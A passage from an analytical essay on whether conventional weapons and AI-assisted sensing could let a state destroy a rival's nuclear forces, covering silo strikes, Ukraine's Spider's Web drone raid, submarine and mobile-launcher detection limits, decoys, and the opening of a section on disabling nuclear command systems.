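Snyder concludes that the conventional missiles are about as lethal to silos as nuclear ones, with kill probabilities "typically well above 90%". With a CEP of 2 metres, all four conventional figures exceed 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that a silo moves as fast as the ground beside it, even when the shock is as brief as a conventional explosion's, and Snyder would like a detailed computer simulation to confirm this. In the worst-case column, the kill probabilities include 35 and 59 per cent. A weapon with those odds is still useful in war, but it is a poor basis for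 trying to disarm a nuclear power.

None of this depends on AI. Both missiles are already in service, and silos don't move, so better target recognition would add little to these numbers.

The percentages apply only to missiles that work and get past air defences, and they don't account for how many missiles the attacker can spare. Suppose an attacker faces 100 silos and each of its missiles has a 92 per cent chance of destroying one. One missile per silo would leave eight silos intact on average, and two per silo would leave fewer than one. If malfunctions and air defences stop three missiles in ten, the chance per missile falls to 64 per cent, and two per silo would leave about 13 intact. The attacker would then need four per silo, or 400 missiles, to get the average below two. It would also have to hit empty silos unless it knew which ones held missiles. It would probably want the same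 missiles, aircraft and ships for the rest of the war.

Snyder acknowledges most of these gaps. It is unclear how accurate the missiles are without satellite navigation, although the US Navy says it can plan Tomahawk missions without it. A barrier over the silo might also protect it by slowing the missile down. If such barriers are cheap, the cost-exchange ratio would favour the defender, but nobody seems to have published that calculation.

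### Three views of a disarming attack

In *Conventional Counterforce Strike* (2011), Tong Zhao, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, modelled an American attack on China's theatre nuclear forces, mainly the missiles and bombers that could hit American forces in Asia but not the continental United States. Zhao reasoned that in a war over Taiwan these were the weapons China would be most likely to use, and so the ones the United States would be most likely to attack. China then had about 99 such land-based missiles and some 20 nuclear-capable bombers.

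Most of China's missiles were safe while they stayed underground. China had reportedly built more than 5,000 kilometres of tunnels, in places hundreds of metres deep in granite. Zhao calculated that a typical American conventional weapon could destroy a target through at most about 25 metres of granite, and the largest bomb then in development through about 35. Bombers parked in the open were easy targets. Mobile launchers on patrol were less vulnerable than the bombers but more vulnerable than the buried missiles. With satellite navigation and constant updates on a launcher's position, most of the attacker's weapons had a better than 70 per cent chance of destroying it with one shot, and three shots made its destruction nearly certain. If China jammed the signals, some weapons had less than a one-in-three chance of destroying even a stationary launcher with six shots. A moving launcher could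 travel about 400 metres in the last half-minute of a weapon's flight.

Zhao concluded that a conventional strike was unlikely to destroy a meaningful part of China's nuclear force. That still seems right, but an attacker may not need to destroy a missile deep in a mountain, because the missile has to come out before it can be used to retaliate. Zhao separately considers "functional defeat", which means damaging a weapon or its facilities enough to make it unusable, and notes that this takes fewer and less powerful munitions than destruction. China's forces have also changed since 2011, when it had only a handful of missiles in silos, which Zhao's analysis did not cover.

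Thirteen years later, Plesch and Galileo's *Masters of the Air* (2024) reached a much bolder conclusion. It found "compelling – if not conclusive" evidence that the United States and its allies could destroy Russia's and China's strategic nuclear forces in a preemptive attack without using nuclear weapons. Its conclusion differs partly because it counts crewed aircraft, missile defences and allied bases in both Europe and Asia, whereas most studies look at one region. It also emphasises Rapid Dragon, which the United States tested off Norway in 2022 and which lets ordinary cargo planes drop pallets of JASSMs. This would ease a shortage of launch aircraft, but not of missiles.

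The obvious objection is that cruise missiles are slow. A Tomahawk has a range of 1,600 kilometres and flies at about the speed of an airliner, so at full range it takes nearly two hours to arrive. An intercontinental nuclear missile takes about thirty minutes. If Russia saw the cruise missiles coming, it would have ample time to launch its silo-based missiles before they arrived.

Plesch and Galileo cite in reply a 2009 report in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, saw no need for weapons that could reach any target within an hour. But that report was about which conventional weapons the United States should buy. It doesn't show that a government with nuclear missiles ready to fire would wait two hours while an attack approached.

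Their better reply is that the two hours only help a defender who notices the attack. They argue that Russian and Chinese early-warning radars are weak against stealthy weapons, although they concede that China's air defences are more varied than Russia's. Snyder agrees that American cruise missiles may be hard to detect reliably, but points out that hundreds of them are less likely to go unseen than a few, and that such an attack would probably come during a war, when the other side was watching closely. Even if nobody saw the missiles in flight, the first explosions would raise the alarm, so the rest would have to arrive within minutes, before Russia could fire its remaining weapons.

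On this evidence, the objection holds for Russia unless its warning or command systems also fail. It is weaker for China, which keeps most of its warheads in storage and might not be able to use two hours as well. Plesch and Galileo are right that analysts should take the possibility seriously, but "compelling" is too strong a word for an attack that requires so many missiles to go unnoticed and then arrive almost together.

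Russian officials have worried about conventional attacks on their nuclear forces for much longer than most Western analysts have. Snyder recounts that near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, Russian experts told the American diplomat Strobe Talbott that, by their calculations, the United States could destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic arsenal with a combination of nuclear and precision conventional weapons. Since 2011 Russia has insisted that any new arms-control agreement cover long-range conventional weapons.

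### Operation Spider's Web

The closest thing to a real test was Ukraine's attack on Russia's bomber bases with small drones on 1 June 2025. According to *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, written at the Center for Strategic and International Studies within days of the raid, Ukraine's security service spent more than 18 months planning the operation. It smuggled 117 drones into Russia and launched them from commercial trucks near the airfields. The drones struck four bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. Russia said it had repelled attacks in three regions but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in two regions, one of which was among those three.

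Ukrainian and outside counts roughly agree on how many aircraft the raid destroyed, but differ widely on how many more it damaged. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that the raid had damaged or destroyed 34 per cent of the bombers that carry Russia's strategic cruise missiles. Ukrainian officials later said that it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13 of them, which would leave about 28 damaged. From the satellite images and videos available in the first days, CSIS identified at least eight Tu-95 and three Tu-22M3 bombers as damaged or destroyed, along with a cargo plane, two radar aircraft and an uncertain number of bombers at the fourth base. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reports that a senior NATO official later put the number destroyed at 10 to 13.

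DroneXL also says, wrongly, that the raid destroyed the airborne part of Russia's nuclear deterrent. CSIS counts about 65 bombers in Russia's strategic nuclear force, a mix of Tu-95s and newer Tu-160s, so eight Tu-95s are about 12 per cent of the bombers. Bombers carry only 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. If those 586 were spread evenly across the bombers, the raid would have removed the carriers for about 2.5 per cent of Russia's strategic warheads. The practical loss may be greater, because many Russian bombers cannot fly at any given time and the Tu-95 has long been out of production.

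AI played a fairly narrow part in the attack. CSIS reports that the drones located and struck targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft by sight. DroneXL says they flew over Russian mobile-phone networks, which suggests operators stayed in contact with at least some of them. Neither account establishes how many drones relied on the AI or for how long. The AI had to pick out large aircraft of known types, standing in the open, at bases the planners had chosen long before. CSIS notes that anti-ship missiles already find and identify targets without outside direction.

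Russia's first response was muted. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, urged the United States and Britain to stop further escalation, the foreign ministry alleged Western involvement, and President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture, even though the raid met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russian doctrine, an attack on critical military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia had reacted just as mildly when Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in 2023. It was much more threatening when it saw Western involvement. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia, Moscow launched a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile into Ukraine.

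American commanders were still discussing the raid more than a year later. The Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (2026) quotes an unnamed official at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. According to DroneXL's account of the same reporting, the official added that the command was looking for ways to protect its NC3 against drones and other threats. A second official said the command was examining counter-drone defence "from both a policy and capability lens". Neither official named a specific programme or the legal powers they wanted.

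A military briefing described waves of 12 to 15 drones over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which houses B-52 bombers, during a week in March 2026. A senator briefed by officials spoke of only five unauthorised flights, one of them by a hobbyist. In August the deputy head of US Northern Command said that the command could not defend the country against a swarm launched from within its borders. However, DefenseScoop (2026) reports testimony that a counter-drone kit had defeated small drones over an American installation described as "strategic", a word the military sometimes uses for nuclear sites.

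### From parked bombers to hidden missiles

Spider's Web avoided the speed problem by launching drones so close to their targets that Russia had almost no time to react. But small drones can destroy only fragile targets. A small charge can easily destroy a bomber, which has a thin skin and full fuel tanks, while destroying a silo, which has an armoured steel door, takes something like the Tomahawk's warhead of several hundred kilograms. So far, the weapons that can break silos need a long flight, so they cannot evade warning as the drones did.

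Mobile launchers are also fragile, and one in its garrison is a similar target to a parked bomber. Once it disperses, the attacker must first find it, which is much harder than recognising an aircraft on a runway. The same is true of submarines once they leave port. The raid is strong evidence that a state can lose nuclear forces it leaves exposed in peacetime or even, as in Russia's case, in the fourth year of a war, but it provides very little evidence about forces that have gone into hiding.

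By the NATO official's count, Ukraine used between nine and twelve drones for each aircraft it destroyed, after a year and a half of preparation, and most of the bomber fleet survived. The attack still served Ukraine's aim of weakening Russian air raids, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would have needed to destroy almost the entire fleet. It would also have needed many more trucks at many more sites, each adding to the risk that Russia would discover the plan.

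The defences against such attacks are fairly ordinary. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends better sensors, hardened shelters in peacetime, and airborne alerts and backup airfields in a crisis. By August 2025 the US Air Force was strengthening defences at its bomber bases, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force accelerates counter drone defenses* (2025).

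### A nonnuclear state that plans such strikes

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it openly plans to attack North Korea's with conventional ones. Its "Kill Chain" strategy calls for strikes on the North's missiles if a nuclear attack looks imminent, so it is preemptive in the sense used here. The strategy also includes missile defence and a threat of massive conventional retaliation against the North's leaders. *The strategic-level effects of long-range strike weapons*, an article on conventional missile strategy, cites a 2021 study by Ian Bowers and Henrik Hiim among those that point to the deterrent benefits of this approach.

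The Korean case is unusual because South Korea is close enough to hit targets in the North with ballistic missiles within minutes, so the objection that cruise missiles are too slow largely does not apply. The North's arsenal is also small, at about 60 warheads. But if each warhead had its own launcher and South Korea destroyed 95 per cent of them, an average of three would survive, and these could be fired at Seoul, which is close to the border.

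The strategy can deter North Korea without being certain to destroy all its nuclear weapons. If North Korea fired one or two to frighten its enemies into backing down, it would risk losing many of the others, which might make a limited nuclear attack less attractive. In their reply to Saperstein's letter, Lieber and Press make a similar case for American counterforce, which they think would be extremely valuable if North Korea began to threaten or use nuclear weapons during a war. But the strategy also gives North Korea a reason to fire early, because it knows the South might strike first. South Korea also has no nuclear forces of its own to deter the use of the surviving warheads, so it must rely on the United States for that.

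Other nonnuclear states may soon be able to make threats of this kind. Snyder lists several that have or are acquiring the Tomahawk or JASSM, including Australia, Japan, Germany, Poland, Finland, the Netherlands and Canada. Few of these countries are known to have plans to attack nuclear forces. But Russian or Chinese planners would probably include these countries' missiles when counting those that could reach a silo.

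### Whether avoiding nuclear use makes an attack more tempting

The nuclear taboo is the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. A leader who would never order a nuclear first strike might consider a conventional one. Zhao quotes the argument that conventional weapons would let the United States attack an enemy's nuclear forces "without crossing the nuclear threshold, and without killing millions". By Zhao's account, a report by the Defense Science Board, an official advisory body, included a scenario in which conventional weapons preempt a regional power's nuclear attack. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, suggested keeping open the option of conventional strikes on "critical targets" in Russia and China, and called the risks manageable.

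The argument rests on three premises:

- The taboo, and not only the fear of retaliation, holds leaders back from a nuclear first strike.
- A conventional attack would escape the taboo.
- It would work nearly as well as a nuclear attack.

The last premise is the weakest. The earlier comparison, between losing A cities after striking first and B cities if the enemy strikes first, can include the taboo. Let T be the number of cities the leader would give up to avoid breaking it. A nuclear first strike then looks better than waiting once q, the chance that the enemy will strike, exceeds (A + T)/B. A conventional strike doesn't break the taboo, so T drops out, but A is probably larger because the strike destroys fewer of the enemy's nuclear weapons.

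If B is 20, a nuclear strike with A at 2 and T at 3 becomes attractive when q passes 25 per cent. A conventional strike with A at 4 becomes attractive at 20 per cent, so it is more tempting even though it is less effective. If the conventional strike would leave enough weapons to destroy ten cities, A is 10 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent, which removes the temptation. The ten-city case seems much more realistic for an attack on Russia. The taboo could matter against a small arsenal such as North Korea's, or in a mixed attack whose planners hoped to use only a few nuclear weapons and found that conventional ones could replace them.

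Leaders might also be tempted by the hope that the victim of a conventional attack would hold back, which Trinkunas and Lin describe. Plesch and Galileo ask whether Russia or China would risk using nuclear weapons first after losing much of their nuclear force, and note that China has pledged never to use them first. They suggest that if Western leaders thought nuclear war was imminent, they might see a disarming conventional strike as the lesser evil.

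Massa takes Spider's Web as evidence that nuclear powers are less likely to answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons than many analysts fear. The raid counts against the belief that any attack on nuclear forces automatically leads to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, the raid destroyed only a small fraction of Russia's nuclear forces, and the bombers were flying conventional raids against Ukrainian cities, so Moscow had little reason to think a disarming strike had begun. Massa accepts that a state might use nuclear weapons to stop an attack that was destroying a large part of its arsenal, as a disarming strike would have to do.

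## Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Conventional weapons can destroy a submarine or a mobile launcher once an attacker knows where it is, and some analysts think AI will make it possible to find them. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, has warned that ubiquitous sensing and big-data analysis may expose even moving targets such as mobile missiles and submarines. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, expects AI to combine data from many kinds of sensors into "splendid situational awareness". Herbert Lin cites both in the Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of a 2023 book by Edward Geist. Geist thinks Gottemoeller and Bracken are wrong, and the published evidence mostly supports him, more clearly for submarines than for launchers.

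### Four tasks at the same moment

An attacker must detect each target, identify it as a submarine or launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and strike it. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a photograph can identify a launcher without showing where it will be two hours later.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that a more sensitive detector misses fewer faint signals but unavoidably flags more noise as targets. A search of a large ocean may require millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is real. If one in 100,000 decisions is a false alarm, a million decisions an hour produce ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, in a search for a handful of submarines.

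Tracking is usually harder. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that retaliatory forces survive largely because an attacker cannot follow them long enough for its weapons to reach them. A disarming strike also requires the attacker to follow all of them at once. Suppose it can track each target 90 per cent of the time, with the gaps falling at random. It could track all of ten submarines at once about 35 per cent of the time, so it could wait for such a moment to strike. But it could track all of a hundred launchers at once for only about 14 minutes a year. If it could track each launcher 99 per cent of the time, that would rise to 37 per cent of the year, so a small improvement in tracking can make a large difference. The attacker would also have to be sure that none of its tracks was false.

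Weather alone can prevent satellites that take ordinary photographs from seeing every target at once. They need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land in about 30 per cent of all hours. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible at the same time in only 64 of 8,760 hours, and moving targets would be harder to observe than these fixed bases.

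### Why seawater defeats most sensors

Seawater absorbs radar and most light but carries sound well, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening, a method called passive sonar. Its range varies widely. In 2021 Chinese naval researchers calculated how well two American systems would work in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between Chinese coastal waters and the Pacific. According to their figures, which Stefanick reproduces, a long array of microphones on the seabed could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, and an array towed behind a ship could do so at 1 to 6 kilometres. A fast submarine makes more noise, so the seabed array could detect it at 50 to 90 kilometres and the towed array at 3 to 49 kilometres.

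Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Stefanick thinks such variations can reduce detection ranges more than decades of making submarines quieter have. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that even a nearby submarine can be hard to detect.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It works against quiet submarines, but other vessels can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect them. The pulse therefore warns the submarine and reveals the searcher's position. These drawbacks matter much less to a navy defending its own waters.

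Magnetic sensors detect the distortion that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, typically from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some developers claim a range of 6 kilometres for quantum magnetometers, which use quantum effects to measure very weak fields. That would require 216 times the sensitivity of a sensor with a 1-kilometre range, and 30 kilometres would require 27,000 times. Sensors that sensitive would also respond to more decoys. But CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* argues that machine learning could combine data from quantum and conventional sensors to reduce false alarms and turn faint signals into tracks good enough for targeting. That could help at short range, but the signal would still weaken with the cube of distance.

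Lasers can reach a depth of about 200 metres, or perhaps 500 in future, according to CSIS. But clouds scatter the light and cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick calculates that a laser on a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as the satellite passed over. Any other object about ten metres across would produce a false contact.

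Radar satellites might detect a submarine's wake, although their radar cannot reach into the sea. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. Fetter and Sankaran think a satellite might detect these in its most detailed mode, but only if the operator already knew where to point it. A submarine travelling at 5 knots, 100 metres down, would raise no detectable waves. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deep, so they can largely avoid the conditions in which radar works best.

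### How long a search takes

Stefanick estimates how long the United States would need to find Chinese or Russian missile submarines, using assumptions that favour the searcher. Ten attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each attack submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour, detects everything within 10 kilometres, never has a false alarm and meets no opposition. The United States also knows which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, so it can assign two attack submarines to each zone of 600,000 square kilometres. Each pair would cover 400 square kilometres an hour and need about 63 days to search its zone once.

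A moving submarine can slip into water that the searchers have already covered. The chance of having found it after time t is therefore

1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the time needed to cover the zone once. To reach 95 per cent takes about three times T, or roughly 180 days. Even then, the chance of having found all five submarines is only 77 per cent. After 60 days it is about 10 per cent.

Under the same formula, T would halve if AI doubled the detection range. But AI would have to increase the range nearly 190-fold to give the same attack submarines a 95 per cent chance of finding a target within a day.

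An attacker preparing in peacetime could avoid the search by following each submarine as it left port, but staying with it for weeks is difficult. Passive sonar shows the direction of a sound but doesn't reliably show its distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is. It generally has to be both quieter and faster than the target to do this undetected. American submarines had that advantage for much of the Cold War, and Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China.

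That judgement is weaker for China. *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), by the British defence think tank RUSI, rates China's current missile submarines as noisier than American and British ones, and expects even the next class to fall short of the best Western and Russian designs. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be confident of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis began. He wanted the Navy to follow every one from port.

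Underwater drones could in principle follow submarines. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about twelve days. Drones would therefore have to work in relays, and each would have to signal its replacement without being detected. Stefanick assumes, generously, that they could do this over 10 kilometres. At that range, the attacker would need about 100,000 drones on station to cover 10 million square kilometres of open ocean, with more in transit and under repair. A small nuclear reactor would give each drone more endurance, but the drone would then need a submarine's soundproofing and would cost nearly as much as a submarine.

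### Protected home waters

American missile submarines rely on the size of the Atlantic and Pacific to stay hidden. Russia and China keep theirs mainly in bastions, areas of sea near home that their own forces protect. Russia's are probably the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's probably include the South China and Yellow Seas. Each country can fill its bastions with seabed sensors, active sonar, mines and patrol aircraft, all supplied from nearby ports.

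While an intruder searches for a missile submarine, the defender uses sensors to search for the intruder. If the defender tends to find intruders three times as fast as intruders find missile submarines, the defender makes the first detection 75 per cent of the time. A missile submarine can also deliberately sail past its own side's sensors to expose anything following it.

China is investing heavily in this kind of defence. Graham and Singer, two defence analysts, describe a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space, which China calls the Transparent Ocean strategy. They regard the network as a threat to American submarines. It could also protect Chinese missile submarines from American ones.

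Stefanick concludes that new technology will help to protect missile submarines faster than it helps to find them, and that they are likely to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years "and beyond". He calls American missile submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable". He concedes that the forecast for Chinese and Russian submarines depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States assigns to follow them, especially early in a crisis, which makes it less certain. The forecast also relies on open sources, and the Cold War showed that a navy can keep a breakthrough in tracking secret for decades.

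### What AI adds at sea

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, argued in 2025 that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s. His argument depends on sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one estimate of where targets are. A single odd sound may mean little, but AI could match it with a magnetic reading, a ripple on a radar image and a vibration in an undersea internet cable. It could also learn how submarines behave and predict where they will go. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University report that looked ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that countering detection "may be insuperable".

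Stupples's main practical example is Sea Hunter, an American uncrewed ship that has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. Following one submarine, however, is very different from keeping track of a whole fleet in hostile waters. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that, in a test, NASA layered several sensors over a small stretch of coastal water and could see everything down to the seabed, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean.

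*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. It found that the gains were incremental and that a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades.

In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, reported that an AI-directed search cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent in a simulation. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* says the system combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of temperature and salinity. RUSI notes that the simulation assumed many layers of linked sensors, and presumably good data on what the target sounded like. China could have these near its own coast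 or at narrow passages, but not across the Pacific. The study is therefore better evidence that China could defend its bastions than that anyone could find American missile submarines.

The most recent technical work is at an earlier stage. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) connects a sonar processor to a language model, which describes the detected target and its physical attributes. The tests used simulated targets, and trials on recordings from the sea are still to come. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2025) suggests simulation as a partial remedy for the shortage of real underwater data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025) gives an optimistic account of neural networks, but one of the successes it describes also relied on artificial training data.

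Simulated results may not hold at sea. *SCTD 3.0* (2026), which presents a large set of real sonar images, warns that detectors trained only on simulated data often perform poorly on real data. Stefanick adds that published neural networks still do worse when the signal is weak relative to the noise, as it would be with a quiet submarine. A navy can record its own waters continuously but has few chances to record an adversary's quietest submarines, so better learning algorithms may well help the defender more.

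### How far a launcher can move between passes

Mobile launchers are in some ways easier targets than submarines, because satellites can observe the ground and launchers mostly keep to roads. But a satellite observes a given place only when it passes over, and the launcher can move between passes. The table is based on an assumed average launcher speed of 40 kilometres an hour.

| Time between passes | Example | Distance the launcher can travel | Area it could be in |
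|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Planet's 21 commercial camera satellites, on average | 160 km | 80,000 km² |
| 48 minutes | Planet's planned larger constellation | 32 km | 3,200 km² |
| 35 minutes | Modelled radar constellation over India, longest gap | 23 km | 1,700 km² |
| 15 minutes | Same constellation, shortest gap | 10 km | 310 km² |

The figures for Planet, an American satellite company, come from Fetter and Sankaran, and those for India come from the design study *Constellation Design of Remote Sensing Small Satellite for Infrastructure Monitoring in India* (2021). The areas are upper limits because the launcher cannot drive everywhere. Still, a conventional warhead has to land very close to the launcher, which could travel about 670 metres in even a one-minute gap.

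The attacker must also allow time to analyse the image, decide and deliver the weapon. A cruise missile fired from its full range takes nearly two hours to arrive, during which the launcher could travel 80 kilometres. The attacker could redirect the missile in flight, but only while still able to see the launcher.

Launchers are more vulnerable when they stop. Suppose a launcher stays in each place for D hours, a satellite spots it at a random moment during the stay, and a weapon arrives L hours later. The chance that the launcher is still there is 1 − L/D, or zero if L is longer than D. With a four-hour stay, that chance is 50 per cent if the weapon takes two hours to arrive and 94 per cent if it takes 15 minutes. Even at 94 per cent, the attacker would have well under a 1 per cent chance of hitting all of a hundred launchers. Crews can lower these chances by moving more often or by timing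 their moves to avoid satellites, whose orbits are predictable.

### Radar coverage and image recognition

Radar works at night and through cloud. One type makes images of the ground, including parked vehicles, and another detects moving ones. A tracker has to switch between the two whenever a launcher stops or starts, and may lose the launcher each time.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office modelled a constellation of radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that its most capable version, with 21 large satellites, could have imaged a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Imaging an area 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution would have required 88 satellites.

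Commercial radar satellites are now much smaller and cheaper, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as those in the 2007 model. At that ratio, matching the model's 21 satellites would take about 2,100 of them. A fleet of that size is now plausible, since SpaceX alone was operating more than 5,800 communications satellites by April 2024. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

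Thomas MacDonald, one of Lieber and Press's critics, simulated the whole process, from satellite detection to attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), he found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, but that countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat the system. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other scholars had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in how crews operate would make the launchers survivable today.

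Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 missile if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he thought the missile was not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack, because the American arsenal was so large. His doubts about tracking count more heavily against a wholly nonnuclear attack, which needs more precise locations.

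These models show that launchers can survive if their crews operate them well, but not whether any country's crews do. Frequent movement costs money, wears out vehicles, risks accidents and makes it harder for leaders to keep control, so governments may keep most launchers in garrison until a crisis. Satellites could then detect preparations to disperse, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who believed war was imminent might strike before the launchers left.

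AI could help most clearly by recognising launchers in satellite images, since thousands of satellites would produce far more images than people could examine. But lorries so outnumber launchers that even an accurate system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system looks for 100 launchers among 200,000 lorries, recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It will flag 99 launchers and 200 lorries, so about two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be lorries. Disguise could make the problem harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle would have looked identical to an ordinary lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one, so even perfect image recognition could not have told them apart.

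### Geist's case against seeing everything

Geist's objection applies to any combination of sensors, however good. His argument, in outline, has four premises:

- To find all of a rival's hidden forces, a state must combine data from many sensors and work out the tracks of many targets at once. Geist and Marjory Blumenthal described the problem this way in War on the Rocks in 2019.
- The number of possible explanations of the data grows explosively, and no known method can always find the best one quickly.
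- The opponent can deliberately add false signals and suppress real ones.
- Better AI and faster computers cannot remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

Geist concludes that total awareness is unattainable. In another review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) traces this conclusion to the problem of reasoning under uncertainty.

If a satellite detects ten vehicles on one pass and ten on the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them. Over five such passes, there are about 10²⁶ possible sets of tracks. A computer can quickly find the best match between two passes without trying every pairing. With three or more passes, the general problem is NP-hard, and most experts believe no method can quickly solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

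But this result is about the worst case. Planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans is also NP-hard, and companies do it every day with methods that find good routes without proving they are the best. Similarly, an attacker only needs tracks that are accurate enough to aim at. It can rule out most of the 10²⁶ possibilities because they require impossible movements, such as a lorry crossing a mountain range in ten minutes. Knowing the roads, the garrisons and the number of launchers reduces the possibilities further.

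The third premise is Geist's best answer to this, since a deceptive opponent can make the real case much harder than a typical one. But the hider usually does this by depriving the attacker of information, not by making the calculation harder. If two identical vehicles enter a tunnel and later come out, the attacker can't work out from the pictures which is which, however much computing power it has. With a sensor that could see inside the tunnel, it would need hardly any. Stefanick notes that tracking algorithms can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense.

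A particular country's ability to hide its launchers depends on the sensors, the terrain and the quality of the deception, so it can't be inferred from worst-case hardness. But hardness makes it very unlikely that any AI could guarantee the best answer quickly whatever the opponent did. This limit matters more for a disarming strike than for most uses of tracking. A system that correctly tracked 95 of 100 launchers would be excellent for ordinary military purposes, but it would leave five launchers able to retaliate.

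### Decoys, jamming and the hider's use of AI

Some effective decoys are simple. Stefanick suggests playing a looped recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. High frequencies might expose the recording as fake, but in shallow water they fade with distance. Russia has advertised a more elaborate decoy, an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres, although it is unclear whether it is in service.

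Satellites may be able to locate land-based launchers and command posts by their radio signals. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce fake transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one. The state could also jam radar satellites with noise or, more subtly, insert false targets into their images, though inserting false targets is technically difficult and requires very accurate knowledge of the satellite's position.

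The hider can also attack the AI that analyses the data. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs designed to make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence. In 2019 they knew of no complete remedy for this weakness. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that, according to the review in *Insight Turkey*, would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead and overload an adversary.

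But sensor fusion makes deception harder. Even if an inflatable launcher fools a camera, other sensors might show that it gives off no engine heat and never sends or receives messages. A good decoy has to produce realistic readings on every sensor the attacker uses and behave plausibly for weeks. The attacker may also learn from a spy or an intercepted message which launchers are real. Stefanick expects generative AI to improve decoys at sea without revolutionising them, partly because simple ones already work.

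The hider's greatest advantage may be that it can keep its best methods secret until it needs them. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so an attacker could not be confident that algorithms trained on peacetime data would work in war. The attacker might learn to tell decoys from real targets during a long conventional conflict, but Fetter and Sankaran think it would be unlikely to have time in the run-up to a nuclear one.

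## Disabling command, communications and warning

An attacker who cannot find every submarine and mobile launcher might instead try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. This looks more promising now that AI systems are very good at finding software flaws. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy called cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and also the most uncertain. The published evidence suggests such an attack might gain the attacker some hours. Those hours could matter a great deal in a strike on silos but would help little against submarines at sea.

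### Disabling, delaying and creating doubt

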